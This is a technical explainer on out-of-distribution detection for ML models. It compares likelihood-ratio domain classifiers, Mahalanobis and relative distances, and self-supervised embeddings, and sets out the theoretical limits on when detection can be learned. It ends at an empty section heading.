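The developer allows a false-alarm rate of 5%. Flagging all news in American spelling uses up that allowance and catches 85% of CNN articles. A detector fitted only to BBC articles would flag the recipes first because they are the rarest kind, using four of the five percentage points to catch 1% of CNN articles. With the last point it could flag a fifth of the news in American spelling, so it would miss 82% of CNN articles instead of 15%.

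The general rule is to compute the likelihood ratio

$$r(x)=\frac{p(x\mid\text{ID})}{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}$$

for each input and flag the inputs for which it falls below a cutoff c. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other rule with the same false-alarm rate has a lower miss rate. The argument is short. Any rival rule must accept some inputs that the ratio rule flags, and flag others in their place. The two groups must have the same total probability under the ID distribution, say a, or the false-alarm rates would differ. The inputs that the rival accepts all have a ratio below c, so their total probability under the OOD distribution is more than a/c. The inputs that it flags instead have a ratio of c or more, so theirs is at most a/c. The exchange can only lose OOD inputs. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, add that the same ratio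 is best whether the developer caps one error rate or weighs the two against each other. Only the cutoff changes.

A domain classifier estimates this ratio. Rewritten as odds, the ideal classifier's probability q from the previous section is

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=r(x)\,\frac{p(\text{ID})}{p(\text{OOD})}.$$

The last factor is the mix of ID and OOD examples in training. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this mix is the same for every input, so the developer can absorb it into the threshold. Their detector identifies unknown objects in street scenes. They paste objects from another dataset into driving images and train a small classifier to separate the features of the pasted pixels from those of ordinary ones. The classifier never has to model either distribution on its own, which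 makes its task much easier. A model of p(x|ID) for news would have to assign the right probability to every sentence, whereas a few features may be enough to distinguish one publisher from another.

The CIFAR experiments of Bitterwolf and colleagues include a test close to this ideal case, on OpenImages photographs held out from training. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the shared binary classifier missed 0.04% of these photographs. The Mahalanobis detector missed 55%, and Outlier Exposure, whose score also depends on class confidence, missed 3.5%. Some of the classifier's success may come from technical differences between the two collections, but those differences would also be present in use if the inputs came from the same source.

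### Low probability under the ID distribution

A detector that uses only ID data has only the numerator of the likelihood ratio, which amounts to the uniform-noise assumption described earlier. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang (2022) says it is a mistake to believe that p(x) should be lower on OOD data. Many researchers had introduced likelihood ratios to fix density models that behaved strangely, but Zhang argues that the ratio is the principled method and that the strange behaviour was to be expected.

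*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case with language models. The ID data were posts from 20 Newsgroups, and the OOD data were sentences from film reviews. When the score was the probability that a Llama 2 model assigned to a text, the AUROC was 0.008, which means that almost every film-review sentence had a higher probability than almost every newsgroup post. Length probably explains much of this. The probability of a text is a product with one factor for each token, so a short sentence usually gets a higher probability than a long post.

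They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on newsgroup posts and divided the probability under the original model by the probability under the copy, which raised the AUROC to 1.000. Both models give high probability to short or generally predictable texts, so the ratio cancels most of that effect. An existing method that measures distances between embeddings also scored 1.000 on this test, so the result is evidence against using raw probability, but not against distance detectors.

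This method used the original model in place of the OOD distribution, so it needed no labelled OOD examples. *FLatS* (2023) similarly substitutes public corpora such as Wikipedia, because developers rarely have real OOD data. The Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees an optimal test only against the distribution in the denominator, so the detector's accuracy depends on how closely that substitute matches the OOD inputs it receives.

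### An example in 100 dimensions

Distance from the ID mean has another weakness, which grows with the number of dimensions. Suppose each input is a list of 100 independent numbers. ID inputs follow N(0, I), meaning that each number is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Labelled OOD inputs follow N(4e₁, I), which differs only in that the first number, x₁, has mean 4. Only x₁ therefore helps distinguish OOD inputs from ID inputs.

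The other 99 numbers have the same distribution in both cases and drop out of the ratio, which leaves

$$\log\frac{p(x\mid\text{ID})}{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}=\tfrac12\bigl[(x_1-4)^2-x_1^2\bigr]=8-4x_1 .$$

With equal numbers of ID and OOD examples, this is also the ideal classifier's log-odds for ID. It is zero at x₁ = 2, halfway between the two means. A detector that flags every input with x₁ above 2 flags the 2.3% of ID inputs more than two standard deviations above their mean and misses the 2.3% of OOD inputs more than two standard deviations below theirs.

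The distance detector uses the sum of all 100 squares, which is also the Mahalanobis score because the covariance matrix is I. The sum averages 100 for ID inputs and 116 for OOD inputs. The difference of 16 comes entirely from x₁, but the other 99 squares make the sum vary by about 14. A false-alarm rate of 2.3% requires a threshold of about 130, at which the detector misses about 81% of OOD inputs. Its AUROC is about 0.77, compared with 0.998 for the classifier.

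The next table repeats the calculation with fewer uninformative numbers, always at a false-alarm rate of 2.3%.

| Dimensions | Misses, ideal domain classifier | Misses, distance from the ID mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 4% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 31% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 81% |

With one dimension, the distance detector is almost as accurate as the classifier. It is slightly worse because it also raises false alarms on inputs far below zero, where this OOD distribution has almost no mass. Each extra dimension adds noise to the distance but doesn't affect the classifier.

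A real classifier has to learn from examples that x₁ is the number that matters. A very simple one uses the difference between the average OOD example and the average ID example as its weight vector. With the threshold again set for 2.3% false alarms, it misses about 4% of OOD inputs when trained on 100 examples of each kind, and about 25% when trained on ten of each. The distance detector misses far more than that, even with the exact mean and covariance of the ID data, so a few labelled examples can make detection much more accurate if they come from the right distribution.

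Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, ran a simulation of the same kind with 1,024 dimensions, only one of them informative, and the plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83. They found a similar pattern in a real network with CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data. OOD images were clearly further from the ID data only along the 120 directions in which ID embeddings varied most. Distances along the remaining directions hardly differed between the two sets but made up a large part of the total distance.

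Training the network to classify the ID data can also remedy this, because it changes which differences the embeddings reflect. Ren, Fort and colleagues measured plain Mahalanobis distance on the same pair of datasets, using a pretrained Vision Transformer, a large image model. The AUROC was 0.67 with the original embeddings and 0.94 after they fine-tuned the model on the classes of CIFAR-100. A distance detector may therefore perform poorly because of the embedding, so it is worth trying to improve the embedding as well, where the developer can.

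### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to each ID class and a background Gaussian to all ID data, ignoring the classes. They then subtracted the distance to the background Gaussian from the distance to each class Gaussian. Uninformative directions contribute about equally to both distances, so their contributions nearly cancel. In the simulation, this raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 1.00 without any OOD data.

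A summariser has no classes, so Ren and colleagues fitted the background Gaussian to web documents from C4 instead. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the BBC embeddings, and μ₀ and Σ₀ those of the C4 embeddings, the relative Mahalanobis distance of an embedding z is

$$(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)-(z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0).$$

In this form, the method relies on domain labels just as the classifier does, and only the plain distance is strictly a distance detector.

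The relative distance is another estimate of the likelihood ratio. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is minus half the Mahalanobis score plus a constant, so the difference of two scores is, up to a constant, −2 log r(z) for the two fitted Gaussians. If both covariance matrices are equal, the terms that are quadratic in z cancel and the score becomes

$$2(\mu_0-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}z+\text{constant}.$$

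This has the same form as a logistic regression score, which is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers plus a constant. In the 100-dimensional example, the relative distance is 8x₁ − 16, which is −2 times the classifier's log-odds, so the two methods rank all inputs in the same order.

With real embeddings, the relative distance and logistic regression differ. The relative distance allows each set its own covariance matrix, so it can represent curved boundaries that logistic regression cannot. But its weights are derived by assuming that both sets are Gaussian. Logistic regression doesn't assume this and uses the weights that best separate the training examples.

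### Results on summarisation and translation

Ren and colleagues tested a summariser, PEGASUS, which is a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned on XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The plain distance used only the BBC sample, while the relative distance and the logistic regression also used the C4 documents. None of the five OOD test sets was used in training. The table gives the AUROC for each when the detector used the input document's embedding.

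| Test data | Shift | Plain distance | Relative distance | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | Near | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.997 |
| 38 news publishers (Newsroom) | Near | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.959 |
| Reddit stories | Far | 0.974 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Forum discussions | Far | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Casual chat (SAMSum) | Far | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

On far shift, even the plain distance is nearly perfect, so the domain labels could add little. They helped mainly on near shift, as the Gaussian example would suggest, because articles from another publisher differ from BBC articles in only a few respects. The score of 0.997 may slightly overstate the classifier's performance, though. C4 comes from a crawl of the web, which contains a lot of news, so the labelled OOD examples may have included articles much like those in the CNN and Daily Mail set.

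The gap was also much smaller when the detectors used the embedding of the generated summary instead of the article. On CNN and Daily Mail, the plain distance reached 0.944, the relative distance 0.958 and the classifier 0.989. Ren and colleagues suggest that poor summaries, with repeated or irrelevant text, look very different from the reference summaries in the training data.

For the English–French translator, the ID data were single sentences from WMT15, a translation competition, and the background was ParaCrawl, a large collection of translated web text.

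| Test data | Plain distance | Relative distance | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2014 | 0.534 | 0.798 | 0.864 |
| News discussions, development set | 0.671 | 0.866 | 0.904 |
| News discussions, test set | 0.670 | 0.863 | 0.904 |
| Legal texts | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.485 |
| Medical texts | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.813 |
| Koran | 0.737 | 0.957 | 0.963 |
| IT texts | 0.828 | 0.959 | 0.928 |
| Subtitles | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.950 |
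| Reddit comments | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.963 |

The classifier and the relative distance, which both use background data, beat the plain distance on every domain except legal texts. Neither is consistently better than the other. The classifier scores two or three hundredths lower on medical texts, IT texts and subtitles, but these gaps depend partly on the background data. When sentences from C4 replaced ParaCrawl, the classifier roughly matched the relative distance on medical texts (0.808 against 0.811) and subtitles (0.987 against 0.985), and came close on IT texts.

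The same change lowered the classifier's AUROC on legal texts to 0.285. An AUROC this far below 0.5 means the detector usually rated legal texts as more typical of the ID data than the ID test sentences. Comparing inputs with background data can cause this error when an OOD input differs from the background in the same way as the ID data. Legal texts may differ from the background in this way because they share vocabulary with the ID data. The plain distance doesn't make this comparison, and its AUROC stayed at chance.

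### Detecting a shift and predicting bad output

Users of a summariser care more about the quality of a summary than about the source of the article, so Ren and colleagues also tested *selective generation*, in which the system withholds outputs it predicts to be poor. Crowd workers rated 100 summaries from each of four datasets, with three workers rating each summary. On a scale from 0.2 to 1, the average rating was 0.698 for BBC articles, 0.624 for CNN and Daily Mail, 0.450 for Reddit stories and 0.376 for chat. The summariser, which was trained on BBC articles, did nearly as well on those from CNN and the Daily Mail, so a detector that rejects everything from those two sources discards many usable summaries.

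The domain classifier's scores for near and far shift overlap, which makes them less useful for deciding which summaries to withhold. For a rough calculation, suppose the four datasets supply equal numbers of articles and the system withholds half of its summaries. If the score ranks chat and Reddit highest, the system withholds exactly those summaries, and the rest average (0.698 + 0.624)/2 = 0.66. If the score picks out BBC articles perfectly but orders the other three sets at random, the system keeps all the BBC summaries and a third of those from each other set, and these average only 0.59.

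To compare real OOD scores, Ren and colleagues withheld an increasing share of the summaries, starting with those that had the highest OOD scores, and plotted the average rating of the rest. A larger area under this curve indicates a better OOD score.

| Score | From the article | From the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 0.464 | 0.469 |
| Relative distance | 0.466 | 0.474 |
| Domain classifier | 0.445 | 0.441 |

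The classifier came last, behind *perplexity* (0.458) and even the plain distance, which it had clearly beaten at detection. Perplexity measures how low a probability the summariser assigned to its own output. It is worse than chance at detecting CNN and Daily Mail articles, with an AUROC of 0.424, but it is somewhat informative about quality. It becomes less informative as inputs move away from the ID data. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.256 on BBC articles and 0.068 on chat.

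Combining the two kinds of score gave the best results. One method converts each score to a percentile and adds the percentiles, so an article at the 90th percentile for relative distance and the 40th for perplexity gets 130. This method gave an area of 0.478 when it used the relative distance of the summary, and a small regression model gave 0.481. Under the combined score, the system withheld summaries of Reddit stories and chat first, and kept every summary of a BBC, CNN or Daily Mail article until it was withholding about 30% of the total.

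The classifier ranked last when people rated 400 summaries, but other measures of quality only partly support that ranking. On ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary, the classifier did slightly better than the relative distance when both used article embeddings (0.217 against 0.214), but worse when they used summary embeddings. Ren and colleagues trust the human ratings more because each dataset has its own style of reference summary. In translation, where quality was measured automatically, the two methods were almost level on input embeddings, at 0.621 and 0.623. So a developer can't assume that a domain classifier will always be the worse guide to quality, but its detection accuracy is little help in predicting how good a guide it will be.

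Paplhám and colleagues explain why OOD detection and deciding when to withhold an output can require different scores. The best score for OOD detection is the likelihood ratio, which does not involve the predictor, while the best score for withholding outputs is the predictor's expected loss on the input. The researchers compared fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty on datasets in which many people had labelled each image, and some methods near the top on one task were near the bottom on another. The legal texts illustrate the difference. Every detector failed to flag them as OOD, but accepting them was right for anyone who wanted a translation, because their translations scored 0.781 for quality, against 0.674 for held-out ID sentences.

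### Detectors that ignore class labels

A detector trained on domain labels learns which differences separate two datasets. Class labels on the ID data also guide training, but some detectors use neither kind of label. They learn an embedding from a self-supervised task, where the training targets come from the data themselves. SimCLR, for instance, trains a network to match two altered copies of the same photograph. The detector then measures distances in the embedding space.

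Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that this must fail under certain conditions, and call the failure *label blindness*. Let an input consist of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂. The self-supervised task depends only on x₁, and the class label depends only on x₂. Training compresses the input, so that the embedding z keeps what the task requires and nothing else. Then z contains no information about x₂:

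$$I(x_2;z)=0,$$

where I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. If the classes in the ID set differ from the OOD classes only in x₂, no score computed from z can tell them apart. Choosing the ID images by class doesn't help either, because selecting on x₂ reveals nothing about an independent x₁.

For example, a network may be able to match two copies of a photograph of a face by the person's features and the background, without using the expression. If the ID data contain only happy and sad faces, an angry face will then have an embedding similar to theirs.

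Real embeddings are rarely that pure, but a little information is not much better than none. Yang, Yu and Desell use Fano's inequality, which links mutual information to a lower bound on the error rate. With seven equally common expressions and no information, any classifier must be wrong at least 86% of the time. If the embedding carries one bit of information about the expression, the bound is still about 34%.

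The test for this problem split a single dataset by class, using a random 75% of the classes as ID data and the rest as OOD data. The paper calls this *adjacent* OOD detection because the two sets can overlap in everything except the class. The supervised baseline was an ordinary classifier's confidence. No method in the comparison trained on labelled OOD examples. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three random splits.

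| Detector | Facial expressions | Car models | Dishes of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with class labels | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR embedding, Mahalanobis distance | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| Embedding from predicting image rotation, Mahalanobis distance | 0.466 | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| Image reconstruction with a diffusion model, best variant | 0.553 | 0.538 | 0.529 |

The detectors without class labels were close to chance on faces and cars, and only SimCLR did noticeably better on food. The supervised baseline did not do very well either, but its embedding had to distinguish the ID classes. Yang, Yu and Desell also tried CLIPN, a detector built on a model pretrained by others on captioned images. Its best variant reached 0.811 on cars and 0.849 on food, but only 0.587 on faces. Web captions often name a car's make and model, but a picture captioned "angry" may not show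 a face.

Common benchmarks can hide this weakness. When the ID and OOD images come from different datasets, they usually differ in many ways, and an embedding that ignores the class can still reflect some of the other differences. SimCLR did well in such tests, and reasonably well on held-out CIFAR classes, which look less alike. Whether label blindness matters therefore depends on the inputs a system will receive. Yang, Yu and Desell give the example of disease images, where a collection can't include diseases that have yet to appear. A new disease may resemble the known ones in most respects, so detecting it requires an embedding that reflects the differences between diseases.

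Labelled OOD examples can provide that guidance only if they differ from the ID data in the relevant way. A domain classifier could be trained with happy and sad faces as ID data and street scenes as OOD examples. It can separate the two sets perfectly without using expressions, so it would probably also accept the angry face as ID.

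## Why a trained detector can accept inputs far from its training data

An angry face has a lot in common with happy and sad ones, but a domain classifier may also accept an input that resembles nothing in either of its training sets, sometimes with near certainty. Several mechanisms can cause this, and collecting more examples of the same two kinds does not remove any of them.

### Regions without training examples

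A detector's training loss is a sum over its training examples, so its output on any other input doesn't affect the loss. Suppose a developer trains a detector to accept BBC articles and flag chat transcripts. It could learn to flag only text that looks like chat, or to accept only text that looks like a BBC article. Both rules can classify every training document correctly, so the training data doesn't favour either one, but the first rule accepts a page of computer code and the second flags it.

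The ideal classifier's probability q is undefined where neither ID nor labelled OOD examples can occur. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend drawing the labelled OOD examples from a distribution with full support, meaning its density is above zero for every possible input. Random noise meets this condition. With noise as the OOD data, q is 0 wherever ID data don't occur, so an ideal classifier would flag every input outside the ID region.

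A real training set can't come close to covering the space of possible inputs. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 colour values. Dividing each value's range into only a dark half and a bright half already gives 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, combinations, and ten million noise images fall into at most ten million of them. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained image classifiers to be undecided on noise, but the classifiers still made confident predictions on images very close to the noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues also warn that convergence to the ideal classifier can be infinitely slow.

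Where there is no training data, a detector's output depends on the form of the model and how it was trained. A logistic regression extends the linear trend it found between the ID and OOD training sets, while a Mahalanobis score rises with the square of the distance from the ID data. The Mahalanobis detector has no evidence from these regions either, but it treats inputs far from the ID data as OOD. For very unfamiliar inputs, that is usually a better guess than a linear trend.

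### A boundary divides the whole space

Such failures can occur even without missing support. In the earlier example with 100 independent numbers, both Gaussians have some density everywhere, and the ideal classifier's log-odds for ID are 8 − 4x₁. The classifier therefore accepts every input with x₁ < 2, however far it is from the training data. The table gives two such inputs. In each, the squares of the numbers not listed add up to their ID average.

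| Input | Log-odds for ID | Probability of ID | Squared distance from ID mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = −10 | 48 | Practically 1 | 199 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 20 | 8 | 0.9997 | 498 |

The distance detector flags both inputs because their distances exceed its threshold of about 130. The first input moves away from the ID data in the direction opposite to the labelled OOD examples, so the classifier's confidence that it is ID increases with distance. The second moves along a direction in which the two training sets don't differ, so the classifier's score doesn't change.

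Both probabilities are calculated correctly. An input at x₁ = −10 is extremely rare under the ID distribution, but it is e⁴⁸ times rarer still under the labelled OOD distribution. If the input must have come from one of the two, ID is by far the better answer. The classifier has no output to indicate that both are implausible.

The classifier can also miss inputs that move far in random directions. When we move each ID input 20 units in a random direction, the classifier flags only about 19% of them, because a random direction in 100 dimensions changes x₁ very little. The distance detector flags practically all of them. At 200 units the classifier flags 46%, and the share approaches one half as the distance grows. On an OOD distribution centred at x₁ = −4, the mirror image of the labelled one, the classifier's AUROC is 0.002, close to the worst possible value of 0.

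The relative Mahalanobis distance can fail in the same way. In this example it equals 8x₁ − 16, so it is −96 for the first input and −16 for the second, both well on the ID side. With unequal covariance matrices, its value far out in a direction u grows in proportion to

$$u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u-u^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}u ,$$

where Σ belongs to the ID data and Σ₀ to the background. This is positive if the background varies more than the ID data along u, and then the detector flags every input that is far enough out. If the ID data vary more, it accepts them. The method therefore keeps the protection of a distance detector only if the background is broader than the ID data in every direction.

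### Growing confidence in ReLU networks

Most image classifiers are built from ReLU units, which output max(0, t) for an input t. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within region l, its logits are a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, f(x) = Vˡx + aˡ. Hein and colleagues consider what happens when one multiplies an input x by an ever larger number α. The point αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of each class changes along a straight line as α grows, and the class with the steepest line pulls ahead of the others without limit. For almost every x there is therefore a class k such that

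$$\hat p(k\mid \alpha x)\to 1\quad\text{as }\alpha\text{ grows}.$$

If there are two classes and their logits differ by 0.2α, the class with the larger logit has a probability of 88% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 50.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- The network must be piecewise linear in the way described. Convolutions, residual connections, leaky ReLU units and the usual kinds of pooling all qualify.
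- No matrix Vˡ may have two identical rows, since two classes with parallel lines could stay level. Hein and colleagues consider this hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.
- Inputs must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs. Nor can anyone multiply a document by ten, although a logistic regression on embeddings behaves in the same way if the embeddings can grow.

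For a detector that uses class confidence, such as Outlier Exposure, the theorem describes a failure, because the system accepts inputs with a high class probability. A binary domain classifier has the classes "ID" and "OOD", so the theorem implies that the detector becomes certain of one of them, which may well be the right one.

Training on labelled OOD examples close to the ID data doesn't necessarily prevent this failure. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) tested this in two dimensions, using the loss on which Outlier Exposure is based and placing OOD examples around the ID data. A ReLU classifier was still highly confident about many points further out. The effect was weaker with sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs.

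Other kinds of model behave differently. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples x₁ to x_N:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{N}\alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}.$$

Far from all the training examples, every bump is close to zero, so all logits are nearly equal and each class gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues calculate a distance beyond which the probabilities are guaranteed to be this close to uniform, within a chosen margin. For example, with ten classes, γ = 1 and weights that differ by at most 10 in total between any two classes, every probability is between 9% and 11% once the nearest training example is more than 2.2 units away.

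Researchers have also modified ReLU networks to get a similar guarantee. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines a classifier with a binary domain classifier whose final weights must all be negative. The ReLU units feeding that last layer can't output less than zero, so the log-odds for ID cannot exceed a fixed constant, and they fall as the units' outputs grow. The combined classifier becomes provably less confident as an input moves away from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a specially designed extra class that eventually dominates the original ones. An ordinary extra class has no such guarantee, because the theorem of Hein and colleagues applies to all K + 1 classes and any of them may receive the highest confidence. Both guarantees describe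 what happens as the distance from the data grows without limit, so they give little assurance about an unfamiliar photograph, whose pixel values are bounded like any other photograph's.

### Shortcuts between datasets

An input can also be unfamiliar in a way that the detector doesn't measure. Labelled OOD examples from another dataset usually differ from the ID data in image quality or formatting as well as in subject. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that detectors overfit these low-level differences and neglect image content, and then do poorly on OOD images from a new source.

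A detector can accept an OOD image with a familiar style even when content is just as reliable a clue as style in the training data. Suppose each image has one number for style and one for content. ID images have the values (3, 1) and labelled OOD images have (−3, −1), so either number alone separates them. If the weights of a logistic regression start at zero, every training step changes them in the ratio 3 to 1, because the style values are three times as large. The ID score is then proportional to 3 × style + content, which equals 10 for an ID image. For a new OOD image with the familiar style and the unfamiliar content, (3, −1), it equals 9 − 1 = 8, which is nearly as high, so the detector accepts that image too.

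The classifier can rely on the shortcut only while style and content coincide in training. If the labelled OOD set also contained images like (3, −1), the classifier could no longer separate the sets by style and would have to use content. But Peng and colleagues point out that image collections from the web often contain ID classes. If dogs appear in both sets, labelled "ID" in one and "OOD" in the other, the classifier can tell them apart only by the style of the dataset, so training on these labels favours the shortcut. Peng and colleagues therefore use an auxiliary collection known to be a mixture, and select likely ID and OOD images from it instead of labelling all of it OOD.

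### Domain feature collapse

Many detectors reuse the predictor's embeddings, and the predictor may have learned to ignore the domain. *Background Matters* (Ding, Pang and Shen, 2023) found that a CIFAR-100 classifier concentrated on the object in an image and neglected the background. Such a classifier can mistake a texture or a house-number plate for one of its classes if part of the picture resembles that class.

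Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, give a theoretical account of this. They divide an input x into class features x_y, which determine the class label y, and domain features x_d, such as whatever makes an image recognisable as an X-ray. The theorem assumes that

- all the training data come from a single domain,
- x_d and x_y are independent, and
- training finds an embedding z that keeps everything relevant to y and is otherwise as compressed as possible.

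The last condition means that z minimises the information bottleneck loss

$$I(x;z)-\beta\,I(z;y),$$

where I is mutual information and β is a weight. The conclusion is that I(x_d; z) = 0, so the embedding contains no information about the domain features.

I(z; y) is the same for every embedding that keeps all the information about y, so among these embeddings the loss depends only on I(x; z), the total amount of information kept. The minimum of that total is I(z; y), where z contains only information about the class, which depends only on x_y and is independent of x_d. Yang, Kar and colleagues give the example of Barney, a purple cartoon character, whom a model might classify as a dinosaur because it never needed colour to recognise dinosaurs.

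Full compression is a very strong assumption because it means the embedding contains nothing except the class, whereas real embeddings also reflect many differences within a class. Yang, Kar and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur, and use Fano's inequality to argue that detection is still unreliable when the embedding keeps only a little domain information. Another gap in the argument is that the theorem's mutual information is an average over training data from one domain, so the theorem doesn't strictly determine how the network embeds an input from another domain. That depends on the form of the network, as it does in any region without training examples.

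Yang, Kar and colleagues used datasets that each cover a single domain, such as colon pathology, satellite images or playing cards. They tested how well nearest-neighbour distances detect out-of-distribution inputs in the embedding space of DINOv2, a large pretrained image model, before and after fine-tuning it on the in-distribution classes. The AUROCs are averages over ten datasets.

| Embedding | Images from other domains | Held-out classes from the same domain |
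|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 0.996 | 0.651 |
| Fine-tuned on the ID classes | 0.910 | 0.758 |

Learning the classes made the embedding better at detecting new classes and worse at detecting new domains, as the theory predicts. But 0.910 is far from chance, so most of the domain information remained. Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the mutual information, so poor detection could mean either that the information is gone or that the detector uses it poorly.

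A domain classifier trained on such embeddings can't recover the information they have lost. Training the whole network on domain labels helps, because the network must then keep whatever separates the ID data from the labelled OOD examples. By the same compression argument, however, it can still discard other features. An embedding that keeps only what is needed to separate BBC articles from chat need not preserve the features that would identify computer code.

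### What no algorithm can learn from ID data alone

A developer might hope that a better algorithm could avoid all of these problems. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied whether this is possible for an algorithm that sees only ID examples. If a share α of later inputs is OOD, the error of a detector h is

$$R^\alpha(h)=(1-\alpha)\times\text{false-alarm rate}+\alpha\times\text{miss rate}.$$

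(The full version also counts mistakes between ID classes.) Detection is *learnable* for a set of possible ID–OOD distribution pairs if a single algorithm, given n ID examples, gets within ε(n) of the lowest error achievable by the available detectors, for every pair in the set and every α. The gap ε(n) must shrink to zero as n grows.

Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this if the set includes all possible pairs, except in the trivial case where there is only one detector to choose from. Overlap between the distributions is enough to cause the problem. In the extreme case the two distributions are identical, and a detector can only choose what share of inputs to flag. If 10% of inputs are OOD, it should flag none, for an error of 10%. If 90% are OOD, it should flag every input. The ID examples are the same in both cases, so the algorithm can't use them to tell the cases apart,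 and the wrong choice gives an error of 90%.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, which doesn't depend on α. The Gaussian example shows why. Suppose the OOD mean lies 4 units from the ID mean in an unknown direction. For any given direction, some detector has an AUROC of 0.998. But the best score averaged over all directions is the distance from the ID mean, which has an AUROC of about 0.77, so no detector can guarantee more than that. More ID examples don't help, because they contain no information about the direction. A few labelled OOD examples do contain this information, which is the advantage of domain labels, but only about the direction in which those examples lie.

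Fang and colleagues show that detection can be unlearnable even when ID and OOD inputs never overlap, in particular when the detectors have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the detectors can label in every possible way, and it is finite for ordinary neural networks. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but this helps little in practice because there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible CIFAR images. An algorithm that accepts only inputs it has already seen would eventually succeed, but only once it had seen nearly all the ID images there are.

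Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen this result. They allow any detector, give the algorithm α, and let the number of examples it needs depend on the ID distribution. Even so, no algorithm succeeds on every pair of ID and OOD distributions that don't overlap, and none can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α). If 10% of inputs are OOD, this bound is 9%, while accepting every input gives an error of 10%.

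Further restrictions make detection learnable again. In the table, "fixed sample size" means that the same number of examples is enough to reach a given accuracy for every ID distribution in the set.

| Assumption about the two distributions | Learnable? | With a fixed sample size? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ | Yes | If the ID data lie in a region of known size |
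| No overlap, and a density that changes smoothly | Yes | If the ID data lie in a region of known size |
| No overlap, and a convex ID region | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, a convex ID region and an ID density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

If the gap τ is known, the algorithm can accept only inputs that lie within τ of some ID example. No OOD input can be that close, so the miss rate is zero, and the false-alarm rate falls as the examples fill the ID region. Fang and colleagues similarly find that nearest-neighbour detection works for far shift if the input space is closed and bounded. However, the method can require an enormous number of examples. If ID data fill a ball of radius 10τ in 100 dimensions, covering that ball takes at least 10¹⁰⁰ balls of radius τ. The method is practical only if the data occupy a much smaller part of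 the space, as natural images probably do.

Smoothness has a similar effect to a gap. Garov and Chaudhuri require a Hölder continuous density, which can't change by more than C‖x − y‖^γ between two points x and y, for known constants C and γ. If the OOD density is Hölder continuous and zero at every ID example, it must be very low nearby. If the ID region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, an algorithm can accept everything between the ID examples it has seen. This fails if nearly all the ID data lie on the rim of a circle, because the straight lines between a finite number of points on the rim miss almost all of the rim. Requiring the ID distribution to have a density rules this case out.

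Fang and colleagues also consider a finite number of possible ID distributions on a bounded space, which is closer to a developer's situation. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each ID distribution, a single detector is close to the best possible on every OOD distribution that may accompany it. This condition is plausible if all the expected OOD inputs are clearly different from the ID data. It fails if the detector should flag some of these inputs in some cases but accept them in others.

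These theorems show that no algorithm, distance-based or otherwise, works for every kind of shift without assumptions. They do not rule out good detection in a particular application. Labelled OOD examples can replace some of those assumptions with evidence, but only for OOD inputs similar to those examples.

### When broad labelled data are enough

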